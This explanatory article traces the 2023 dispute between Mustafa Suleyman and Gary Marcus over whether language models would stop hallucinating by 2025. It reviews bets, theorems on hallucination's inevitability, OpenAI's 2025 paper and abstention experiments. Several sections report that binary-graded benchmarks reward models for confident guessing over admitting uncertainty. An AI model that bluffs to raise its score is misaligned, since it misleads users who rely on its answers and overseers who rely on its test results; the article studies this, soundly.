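# Gary Marcus and Mustafa Suleyman on whether language models would stop hallucinating by 2025

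## Suleyman's forecast and Marcus's offer to bet

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the chatbot company Inflection AI, predicted on X that hallucinations by large language models would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of these models, offered to bet him $25,000 that he was wrong.

Suleyman had earlier co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought. He is now chief executive of Microsoft AI, as Lichtenberg reported in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (December 2026). Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University who founded and ran Geometric.AI, a machine learning company that Uber bought. He has long doubted that companies can reach general intelligence by making the same kind of model ever larger, as he argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025).

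A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text which words tend to follow which. Given an opening, it computes a likely next word or piece of a word, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The linguist Emily Bender described this to the Associated Press as "modeling the likelihood of different strings of word forms" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’*). Developers first pretrain a model on text to produce a base model, which can continue a passage but does not yet behave like an assistant. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer. In a 2024 interview, *Mustafa Suleyman Interview Defining AI Intelligence*, Suleyman said that for this stage Inflection paid people to read long conversations, compare replies from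 two models, and pick the one that better fitted a detailed written policy.

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented court case in a legal brief. Marcus prefers the word "confabulation". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to students who guess at a hard exam question when they are unsure. A model can instead abstain, replying "I don't know" or something similar without giving a specific answer. Developers can also use retrieval, which supplies the model with documents or search results to draw on while it answers, so that it doesn't depend only on what it learned in training.

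### The exchange on X

Gordon Crovitz quotes the June discussion at length in *AI gets accurate*, a prediction for 2024 on the journalism site Nieman Lab. Crovitz, co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, took the exchange as a reason for optimism.

Suleyman posted first. He followed his forecast with "That is a big deal" and wrote that its implications went much deeper than the threat from today's models getting things a bit wrong. He seems to have meant that people worried about current errors were missing how much would change once the errors were mostly gone. Crovitz quotes no argument from him for the date.

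Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, replied, "Bet?" Marcus wrote of Suleyman, "I offered to bet him $25k; no reply thus far", and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to double the wager. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former senior Google executive who had founded the search engine Neeva, asked Suleyman to elaborate and perhaps point to relevant papers, adding that "the output is only as good as the input". Much of the input for these models comes from the internet, which contains false claims.

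Marcus then returned to the thread and told readers to "Pay attention to the fine print on this." He reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" to mean that a model "still goofs 20% of the time(!)". Marcus rejected that definition, writing that providers of news, biography or medical information cannot make things up that often, and that if the big companies cannot do better, the law should hold them responsible for their errors.

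Marcus complained of silence in the first post and gave a definition in the second, so if he reported Suleyman correctly, Suleyman must have replied in some form between the two. Crovitz does not quote that reply, and no statement of the 20% figure in Suleyman's own words has been found. The only source for the figure is therefore a single post by Marcus, who wanted to bet against him. The figure is somewhat more credible because Marcus included Suleyman's handle in the public post, where Suleyman could have corrected it.

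There is no record that the two men ever agreed to a bet, and Crovitz, writing months later, still called it "a proposed bet". No terms survive from June 2023 as definite as those of Marcus's later wager on AI progress with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage published a list of ten tasks, set the end of 2027 as the deadline and left the verdict to a panel of judges. If AI systems can perform eight of the tasks by then, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses; if they can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

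### What Suleyman left open

Even with the 20% figure, nobody could have settled the bet without agreeing on other terms, starting with which questions to ask, because error rates vary enormously with the question. NewsGuard had tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard on a sample of significant falsehoods in the news, and Crovitz reports that the chatbots spread the falsehoods between 80% and 98% of the time. NewsGuard was looking for failures, so these rates don't describe everyday use. A fall to 20% on such a test would remove at least three quarters of the errors, which many people would call "largely eliminated". But if the questions were easy, a chatbot might already have been under 20% when Suleyman made his forecast in 2023, and the forecast would have been met without any improvement.

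The definition is also odd because 20% is a level, whereas "largely eliminated" describes a change from some starting point. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were estimating the chance of such a change at the time. Their question, *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023), opened on June 12 and covered releases up to June 30, 2025, with GPT-4 at its release as the baseline. If GPT-4 had been wrong on 30% of some set of questions, a successor that was wrong on 20% would satisfy the definition Marcus reported, but it would need to get down to 6% to meet the Metaculus threshold.

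A model's measured failure rate depends on how abstentions are counted. If a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and replies "I don't know" to the other 20, its error rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions, is 20%. As a share of the 80 questions it attempted, wrong answers make up 25%. Its guessing rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of the 40 questions it did not answer correctly, is 50%. A user who needed an answer every time might count the abstentions as failures too, which would give a failure rate of 40%. Marcus used the word "goofs" and complained about models that "make stuff up", which suggests that he meant false statements and would not have counted an "I don't know". Suleyman's view on this is unknown. A model that abstained on every question would have an error rate of zero, so a serious bet would also have had to specify how many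 questions the model must answer.

A forecast about language models could mean the model alone or the product people use, with search or other retrieval attached. Crovitz clearly had products in mind. He credited the better answers of Microsoft's Copilot to its access to NewsGuard's source ratings and catalogue of false claims. Microsoft licenses both from his company, so he was also praising his own company's products. Suleyman ran a company whose main product was a chatbot, and when he returned to the subject in 2025 he named retrieval as one source of progress. He would probably have counted improvements from retrieval, though he did not say so in the posts that Crovitz quotes.

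The date is also ambiguous. Strictly, "by 2025" means before January 1, 2025, about eighteen months after the post. Many people would also accept any time up to the end of 2025, which gives the developers another twelve months. The field moves so quickly that the choice of date could decide the bet, so the measured error rates have to be checked against both dates.

Suleyman's later remarks make the 20% threshold look stranger. In the 2024 interview he warned startups that they could get "an 80% prototype going" that might look good, but that consumers expect consistently high quality, which he called "the 99th percentile experience". He said that a single hallucination "breaks trust" and loses the company its customer. He was talking about the whole experience of a product, not the share of facts that a model gets wrong, so his 80% and Marcus's 20% may be largely unrelated. Still, it is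 hard to believe that someone who thought this way would be content with a chatbot that got one ordinary question in five wrong. Perhaps he had hard questions in mind, or Marcus compressed a longer answer.

### Similar forecasts from 2023

Many others made forecasts like Suleyman's. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave much the same timetable that month on a visit to New Delhi. Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who was trying to get AI systems to invent South Asian recipes, told him that a hallucination in a recipe becomes a serious problem, and asked for his view. As O'Brien reported in August, Altman thought OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", or between December 2024 and June 2025. By then, he said, "we won't still talk about these". He gave no error rate, and his test was whether people would still be discussing the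 problem. He also told the audience that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth did.

Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and a Microsoft board member, made a stronger claim in September. He told *Time* that hallucination was "a solvable problem" and that he would bet "any sum of money" that developers could bring it down to about the rate of human experts "within months", according to a Substack post Marcus wrote two years after ChatGPT's release. For most purposes this is a much stricter standard than 20%, on a much shorter schedule. His claim is no easier to score, because experts in different fields make mistakes at different rates and "months" has no upper limit.

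Hoffman's forecast also lends Suleyman's less support than an independent one would. In Greylock's *The AI Friend Zone*, Hoffman recalls founding Inflection AI in early 2022 with Suleyman and the researcher Karén Simonyan. The two men presumably saw much of the same research and shared an interest in the company's success.

Marcus tried to take up this bet too. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), he recalled that Hoffman had bet hallucinations would "go away in three months" and would not accept his offer of $100,000. Unless he was recalling a separate conversation, Marcus remembered a stronger forecast than the one *Time* printed, which was that hallucinations would fall to a human-expert rate "within months". His paraphrase of Suleyman therefore also calls for some care, although he posted it in the same month as Suleyman's forecast, not two years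 later.

Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, was more guarded. She told O'Brien that the models are designed to predict the next word, so "there will be some rate" at which they do it inaccurately. Bender said, "This isn't fixable", and Marcus argues separately that the errors come from the way the models work.

### Suleyman's forecast for 2025

Suleyman, by then at Microsoft, published a new forecast on January 1, 2025, the day the stricter of the two deadlines ran out. It appeared in *Agents of action*, his piece for the New Year issue of The Batch, the newsletter of the education company deeplearning.ai. The issue, *Happy New Year! Hopes For 2025*, collected the hopes of several people in the field. Most of Suleyman's piece is about AI that can see a user's screen and act on the user's behalf, but two paragraphs in the middle are about hallucinations.

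Suleyman expected "enormous progress" in reducing hallucinations, but described them as "still a critical blocker for widespread adoption of AI", because people who doubt what an AI tells them will use it for less. That description suggests he did not consider the problem largely eliminated, though he did not mention the 2023 post. He now predicted that developers would not get rid of hallucinations entirely, but that within a year "we won't be fussing about them as much". He wrote that an AI would be at least as reliable as a search engine on "most topics", and probably more so. He expected the gains to come from many improvements rather than a single technical advance, including better models, better retrieval and better grounding, which means tying an answer to the sources supplied.

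Suleyman had never promised complete elimination, so his statement that some hallucinations would remain does not by itself contradict the earlier forecast. The larger change is that in 2023 he spoke of the errors themselves, and in 2025 of how much people would worry about them and how AI would compare with search. People may worry less because the models have improved, or because they have got used to checking the answers. The comparison with search is closer to being testable, but a search engine returns a list of pages and leaves the user to judge them, so a tester would first have to decide what counts as a wrong result. "Most topics" also leaves room for failure in some, possibly including law and medicine, where an invented answer can do serious harm.

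Marcus, by contrast, wrote in his list of *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that hallucinations would "continue to haunt generative AI". He gave no error rate either, and both forecasts, as worded, could come true.

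## Marcus's argument that hallucination is built into language models

Marcus argues that language models hallucinate because of how they produce text, so they would still make some errors even with perfect training data. He makes the case most briefly in a post he titled *Humans versus Machines*.

Marcus traces language models' false statements to how the models generate text. These statements are not lies, because a model has no intentions. It predicts likely words in the same way whether the resulting sentence is true or false, and nothing in the process compares the sentence with a record of facts. He writes that the models "NEVER fact-check what they say" and that they have no reasoning reliable enough to guarantee their inferences. A useful model must also write sentences that never appeared in its training text, which it does by extending the patterns it has learned. Some of these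 new sentences are false, even if every sentence in the training text was true.

In the interview *Not on the Best Path*, Marcus told Leah Hoffmann about a small experiment he ran in 1998, which illustrates the point about perfect data. He trained a simple neural network to copy its input, using only even numbers written in binary. The network copied some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones, even though its training examples contained no mistakes. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so none of the examples had ended in 1. But the network had never seen an odd number, whereas a large language model has read about most famous people many times.

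### The biography of Harry Shearer

In May 2025, in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, Marcus applied the argument to a false biography of Harry Shearer, an American actor who voices many characters in *The Simpsons*. The biography came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with Google's search results. It was right about *The Simpsons* and about Shearer playing the bass player in the film *This Is Spinal Tap*. But it named the character David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls, connected Shearer with *Jaws*, which he had nothing to do with, and described him as British, although he was born and raised in Los Angeles.

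Marcus compares the model's output to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill in the blanks in a ready-made text. The template here is roughly "[person] is a [nationality] [profession] known for [work]". Shearer's name and Spinal Tap occur together so often that the model fills the last blank correctly. For the nationality, it has competing associations. Shearer belongs to groups, such as actors, comedians and musicians, that include many British people, so the words for those groups often appear near "British". The model represents his name as a position in a space with many dimensions, and it writes "British actor" because phrases in that region are often followed by words like these, which makes them a likely continuation.

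This reconstruction is plausible, but Marcus did not examine the model, and he does not explain why it made the error about Shearer in particular. Most American comedians have the same kind of association with British ones, and chatbots usually get their nationality right. A simpler explanation may be that Spinal Tap is a fictional British band, so Shearer's name must often appear near "British". That would still fit Marcus's general argument, since the model would be following words that occur together without checking where Shearer was born. The error could also have come from a web page that Google's system retrieved, in which case the example would be weaker evidence of what a language model does on its own.

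Marcus explains invented citations in much the same way. The model has learned what an academic reference looks like, and fills the format with a title, a journal and page numbers that may not exist.

### What he claimed in 2001 and what he claims now

Marcus traces this argument to his first book, *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), which discussed the human mind and multilayer perceptrons, networks of simple units arranged in layers. He argued that the mind distinguishes individuals from kinds, such as Felix from cats in general, and that the usual ways of representing things in these networks could not support this distinction. A system that lacks the distinction may wrongly assign a trait to an individual because the trait is common among similar individuals. For example, it may describe an actor as British because many actors are.

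Marcus (2025) makes the link to hallucination in a later account, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. He writes that he had warned in the book of hallucinations as a form of overgeneralization, "an inevitable downside" of networks without database-like records of individuals. That was a good prediction, but the book could not have proved anything about today's models, which use the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017. In 2001 Marcus explicitly limited his criticism to multilayer perceptrons and wrote that he could not rule out alternatives that nobody had yet proposed.

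Marcus wrote in May 2025 that language models "on their own may never" be able to check their output reliably against something as simple as Wikipedia. This is narrower than claiming that AI will always hallucinate, since he expects the field to do better eventually, probably with systems that store facts explicitly, as "first-class citizens". His argument is also compatible with a falling error rate in ordinary language models in the meantime. He made a separate judgment about the timetable in 2023, when he wrote in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* that he saw no reason to expect a solution "soon".

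As an alternative, Marcus favors neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, such as databases, logic and ordinary computer code. He told Hoffmann that neural networks resemble fast, automatic human thought, that classical AI resembles slow deliberation, and that people do better than current AI because they have both. Belle and Marcus argue for combining the two approaches in their paper *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*.

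Some experimental evidence supports such hybrids. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites a Tufts University test on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked pieces in a permitted order. A neural network combined with a planning program solved the three-piece version 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural robot model. The hybrid also solved 78% of attempts at a four-piece version it had not trained on, which the purely neural models never solved. But the researchers built the hybrid for this one kind of task, as Marcus acknowledges, and moving pieces correctly is very different from writing an accurate biography of an actor.

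Other prominent researchers doubt the neurosymbolic approach. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing prize, as saying that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic part "is probably a mistake". Sutton is known for arguing that general methods that learn from more computation eventually beat systems with human knowledge built in. Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with how neural networks learn, although he shares Marcus's view that language models alone will not lead to general intelligence.

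### Whether the errors must be frequent

The argument gives a good reason to expect some errors, but not an estimate of how many. A thermometer also produces right and wrong readings by the same process, without checking them, yet it can be accurate nearly all the time. A language model's error rate depends on how closely the likely words match the true ones, and we can find that rate only by measuring it. If Suleyman really did allow for errors 20% of the time, Marcus could be right about the cause of hallucination and still lose the bet.

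The mathematical work has the same gap. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that a model that gives every possible string of text some probability must hallucinate with some probability, though that could be one time in a trillion. The paper also derives lower limits on the error rate of models whose confidence matches how often they are right. These limits hold even under ideal conditions, which supports Marcus's point about perfect data. Kalai and colleagues, whose OpenAI paper has its own theorem about error-free training data, answer that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models".

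The best-known formal result is much more sweeping. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs in some possible world. Their assumptions are:

- Every question has exactly one correct answer, which some computer program could work out.
- A language model is any computer program that always produces an output.
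- The model learns about the truth only from examples of questions with their correct answers. It can have as many as it likes, but always a finite number.
- A model hallucinates if, however long it trains, it still gets at least one question wrong.

The proof starts with two numbered lists, one of all the models under consideration, at every stage of their training, and one of all possible questions. It then defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models' outputs. The answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output, the answer to question 2 differs from the outputs of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 1 is therefore wrong on every question, model 2 on every question from the second onward, and every later model on infinitely many questions too.

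Nobody thinks that the facts of our world are arranged to contradict language models in this way. Xu and colleagues argue that their result still applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it, and they give examples of tasks that real models would fail. One is to list every string of a given length made from two letters. At length 30 there are more than a billion strings, and the number doubles with each extra letter. But they acknowledge that the theorem does not explain errors on problems that a model has the computing power to solve. Stating where an actor was born is such a problem, so the theorem does not explain the Shearer biography.

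The theorem's definition of hallucination is also broader than most people's. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything counts as a language model under the theorem, so in some possible world even that reply is a hallucination. Xu and colleagues avoid this by limiting their practical conclusion to models that eventually answer some question outside their training data.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a slightly stronger version, in which there is a single set of truths about which every model hallucinates. They object that the theorem concerns how many questions a model gets wrong, not how often people will ask them. They prove that a training method can push the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as desired if the answers in the training data are correct, the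 training questions are a random sample of the kind that users will ask, and there are enough of them. To know in advance how much data is enough, the developer also needs some information about how long the questions tend to be. The result needs no assumptions about grammar, or about whether a computer could work out the truth.

Both theorems can be true because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suzuki gives an example with whole numbers in slides for a talk on the paper. Suppose 0 comes up with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are 20 or higher, but the chance of getting any of them is 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. A model that failed only on those numbers would fail on infinitely many inputs, but a user would rarely see it fail.

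The proof uses a deliberately crude method that Suzuki and colleagues call the Rote Memorizer. It stores every training question with its answer, returns the stored answer when the question comes up again, and otherwise returns nothing. With enough data, it will have stored nearly every question that users ask, but the amount needed is enormous. There are about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> possible strings of 20 characters using 26 letters and a space, and even asking where Harry Shearer was born takes more than 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues say that real models may need far less data, because language has structure that their proof ignores, but they don't show how much less.

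The reply refutes the claim that Xu's theorem makes frequent errors unavoidable, but it does little to weaken Marcus's argument. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucinations are a practical problem, the data or the algorithm is at fault, and Marcus has always blamed the algorithm. Their Rote Memorizer is also a lookup table, which is much closer to the explicit store of facts Marcus wants than to a program that predicts the next word. It never hallucinates in the ordinary sense, since it gives either a correct stored answer or no answer.

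Some researchers still cite the stronger reading. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), published nine months after the reply, cites Xu's theorem among its proofs that hallucination is "mathematically inevitable". It also lists causes that developers can address, including gaps in the training data and tests that reward confident guesses.

### Models that search and check their sources

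Many chatbots can now search the web and run code, so the product as a whole has some means of checking what the model writes. Xu and colleagues say their main theorem is "inapplicable" to models with such help, because these models get information about the truth from outside their training examples. They leave open how well such help works on a large scale.

Marcus's argument still partly applies to models that use retrieval. Retrieval makes the correct words more likely, but the model still writes its answer by predicting words and can misread or ignore a retrieved document. *New sources of inaccuracy* (2025) gives this as the reason systems with web search still hallucinate, even though search makes them more accurate. Marcus also cites a test in which models answered questions wrongly despite having been given the news articles that contained the answers.

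A separate checking step would help more. If a model's draft contains a false claim 10% of the time, and a checker misses one false claim in ten, only 1% of answers would reach users with an error. This assumes the model and the checker fail independently, which is optimistic if both are language models trained on similar text. Xu and colleagues are right that combining models cannot eliminate every error, but a tenfold reduction would matter a great deal to users and to anyone scoring Suleyman's forecast.

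Marcus has welcomed these additions. In his July 2025 essay, he classed GPT-2 as a pure language model, thought GPT-4 probably wasn't one, and said OpenAI's o3 certainly wasn't when it ran code. He wrote that such tools make "a huge difference", but noted that o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor o1, and argued that AI needs much deeper integration than "a mere bolt-on". One likely reason for the mixed results is that running code helps to check calculations but not most facts about a person's life.

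In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), Marcus wrote that the advance was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Leaked source code showed that a 3,167-line program at its center relied on conventional if-then rules, with 486 branch points, and he took this as vindication. When someone on X later asked why he saw the labs' use of such tools as a failure, Marcus replied, "I don't!" But he also wrote in 2026 that Claude Code "still makes plenty of mistakes, and still can't be trusted", and he calls the neurosymbolic approach a starting point.

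Marcus's position is consistent, since he was arguing for hybrid systems long before ChatGPT. But he uses "neurosymbolic" so broadly that it covers any model that runs a Python script, which includes most of the leading AI products. If those products stopped making things up, he could credit their symbolic parts. A language model that rarely hallucinated without search, code or other tools would be stronger evidence against him.

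## OpenAI's 2025 paper and how the two sides read it

In September 2025, three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech published *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which gives a different explanation from Marcus's. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable in a base model, and that these errors survive post-training largely because the usual tests reward guessing. On this account, developers could greatly reduce hallucinations by changing the tests, without inventing a new kind of model.

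### Why base models make errors

Pretraining teaches a base model to produce text like its training text. Kalai and colleagues compare this with judging whether a statement is valid, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. A model that produced only valid statements would in effect have made that judgment about every statement it could produce. Producing valid text is therefore at least as hard as recognizing it, and whatever makes recognition difficult will also cause errors in generation.

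To make this exact, they imagine a test. Half of it consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the language the model is learning, and half consists of plausible errors picked at random. A base model can take the test without further training, because it gives every statement a probability. If the probability is higher than 1 divided by the number of plausible errors, the model's verdict counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". Assuming that the training text contains no errors at all, they prove that

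err ≥ 2 · err<sub>iiv</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the base model produces an error when it generates text.
- err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that it gets wrong.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors. There are usually far more ways to be wrong than right, so |V|/|E| is small.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements that it rates above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the language.

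Suppose the language consists only of statements giving the birthdays of 1,000 people, who all come up equally often. A base model has learned 700 of the birthdays and guesses the other 300 at random. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so |E| is 364,000. Each also has two valid statements, the right date and "I don't know", so |V| is 2,000. The model gives each of its guesses a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so it misclassifies the right dates for those 300 people as errors. These dates make up 30% of the valid half of the test, or 15% of the whole, and the model makes no other mistakes. δ is zero because the 700 known birthdays make up 70% of both the language and the model's output. The bound is 2 × 0.15 − 2,000/364,000 − 0, or about 29.5%. The model's actual error rate is 29.9%, because a random guess is right one time in 365.

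The proof adds up the two ways of failing the test. A model that accepts an error as valid gives it a probability above the threshold, so it will sometimes produce that error. A model that rejects a valid statement gives too little probability to something people really say, and the missing probability goes to errors, except for what goes to other valid statements it rejects or to statements it accepts. The first exception is small, and the bound subtracts |V|/|E| to account for it, while δ covers the second.

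Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model produced the statements above the threshold too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its fit to the training text, and training would usually make that correction. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

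In practice nobody can count the birthdays that a model has failed to learn, so the paper estimates them from the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. It uses Alan Turing's idea that if many of the things in a sample turned up only once, many others probably didn't turn up at all. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. These errors fall mainly on birthdays that the model never saw, rather than on those it saw once.

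Kalai and Vempala had already proved a version of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the new paper extends it to models that answer questions and can abstain. The 20% estimate is approximate because it leaves out some corrections for chance. These lower the guaranteed minimum to roughly 18% with 100 million training examples, before any allowance for miscalibration, and to under 8% with one million. The paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate is close to 20%, so the estimate could not be much higher.

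This result applies only to arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from other facts. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often in their training data. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although they had told it to answer only if it knew. The same model miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one. Better models can remove errors like the miscount, but they cannot work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning.

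### Why post-training leaves them in place

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" about the strangers. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to do so because developers want high scores on well-known benchmarks, and most of these use binary grading. At 30% confidence, a model's expected score is 0.3 points if it answers and zero if it abstains. Even at 1% confidence, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining under binary grading.

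The paper reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, and found that nine used binary grading. The exception was WildBench, which uses a language model to mark replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, an "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points for failing to help, while a fair answer containing a hallucination could earn 5 or 6.

This review shows that the incentive exists, but not how much hallucination it causes. OpenAI concedes in its announcement that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Grading can affect hallucination only through developers, who choose training methods and release models partly based on their scores. That is very plausible, since laboratories advertise these scores, but the paper contains no experiment in which changing a benchmark changed a model.

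The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. With this penalty, answering has a positive expected score exactly when the model's chance of being right is above t. For a target of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so it does better to abstain.

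| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering if 30% sure | Expected score for answering if 70% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −2.0 |

The version of the paper dated September 4 mistakenly gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds, so a model that was 70% sure would gain a little by answering when the instructions told it not to.

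Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Several Indian entrance exams use or have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions to state the penalty, so that a single model can adjust to different targets, and they want established, widely used benchmarks to adopt this scoring. They think a few extra hallucination tests would make little difference while hundreds of other tests still rewarded guessing.

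### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Searches turned up no comment on the paper from Marcus or Suleyman. Kalai and colleagues agree with Marcus's earlier argument that perfect training data would not prevent errors, and they expect real data, which contains mistakes and half-truths, to cause more of them.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" disagrees with Marcus about next-word prediction. Under the heading "Not merely autocomplete", it argues that the bound holds for any method of fitting a model to the distribution of language, including methods that don't work one word at a time. It says that generating text word by word matters no more, statistically, than the fact that people speak one word at a time. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since OpenAI's announcement of the paper has a section called "How hallucinations originate from next-word prediction". Marcus's deeper complaint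 is that models don't check their sentences against the facts, and that would also be true of a model that had learned the distribution of language in some other way.

The larger disagreement is over what this implies. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", meaning that a developer can avoid the bound by making the model abstain more often than its training text would. For example, if the birthday model says "I don't know" about the 300 people instead of guessing, its error rate drops to zero. δ rises from zero to 0.3, because 30% of its output now consists of statements that never occur in the language it learned, and the bound no longer guarantees any errors. The model is now miscalibrated only in the sense that its output departs from that language, and a user would find its confidence more trustworthy than before.

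"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that a program can avoid hallucinating by describing a simple one, which has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Like the Rote Memorizer, it is closer to what Marcus recommends than to a chatbot, and it answers very few questions. It is harder to build a model that answers as wide a range of questions as ChatGPT and still detects when it is about to give a wrong answer.

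Many readers nonetheless took the paper as an admission that hallucinations are inevitable. Computerworld's headline was "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws". In a guide for students, the Illinois Tech library cites both that article and the paper, and says that hallucinations "are inevitable, even if their frequency can be reduced". In the TechCrunch article *Are bad incentives to blame for AI hallucinations?*, Ha (2025) described OpenAI as acknowledging a challenge that "will never be completely eliminated". Those words are not in OpenAI's announcement, where Kalai and colleagues list "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception and reply, "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain."

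The confusion may come from another statement in the announcement, that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable. A model that cannot answer every question correctly can still avoid giving false answers. But OpenAI was claiming only that this is possible in principle. In the same announcement, it calls hallucination "stubbornly hard to fully solve" and says that ChatGPT still hallucinates. The proposed grading would not eliminate errors either. With a target of 0.75, a model could follow its instructions perfectly and still be wrong in nearly a quarter of the answers it gave.

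Commentators divided along similar lines. The Illinois Tech guide favors the view that hallucination is built into language models, quoting a description of them as "not designed to represent the world at all" but to produce convincing text. Russ Abbott, who writes on Substack, also rejected OpenAI's explanation in *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*, which is subtitled "I don't buy it." OpenAI itself takes the more hopeful view that the problem is fixable, and its announcement calls better grading "a straightforward fix". The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* presents the explanation as a discovery, though it calls the industry's progress since ChatGPT "woefully inadequate" for serious work.

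### Objections to the remedy and tests of it

People may not want a chatbot that keeps saying "I don't know". A company whose model abstained on a third of questions could lose customers to one whose model guessed, even if the guesses were often wrong. OpenAI's stated policy is that an error is worse than an abstention, but customers might not agree. The paper answers this objection better by pointing out that a model can express uncertainty in other ways, such as leaving out a doubtful detail, asking a question, or saying "sometime in autumn" instead of inventing a date. Stated confidence targets would also let users who prefer a guess ask for one.

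Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model has to withhold in *I-CALM*, where they changed only the prompt. They told models that a right answer was worth 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an "I don't know" 0.4, so a model should answer only if it is more than 70% sure. They also asked models to state their confidence and added five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." When a model abstained, the researchers made it guess to see whether it had been right to abstain.

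On PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini normally answered about 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the new prompt it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were wrong. It held back about 64% of the answers that would have been wrong, but also 19% of those that would have been right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from about 52% to 20%, which happens to be the level Marcus attributed to Suleyman. A user would see much less improvement, since more than a third of the answers given were still wrong. Ranking the model's answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number left 32% of them wrong, so the full prompt was not clearly the best method for this model.

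Telling a model to say "I don't know" when unsure, without telling it how answers would be scored, was a cruder method. Given this instruction, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions and lost more than half of its correct answers. Meta's small Llama model stopped answering almost entirely.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with the proposed penalty, using the instruction from OpenAI's paper and varying the confidence target at random from question to question. This failed, because the model abstained about equally often whatever the target was, and too often even when the target was zero. Training the model to state a probability with each answer, and using a separate rule to withhold answers below the target, worked better. This model was trained only on mathematics, but on SimpleQA,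 a test of short factual questions, its stated confidence was about as well calibrated as that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it got far fewer answers right. That supports a claim in OpenAI's announcement that a small model can recognize when it is likely to be wrong even if it can answer few questions correctly.

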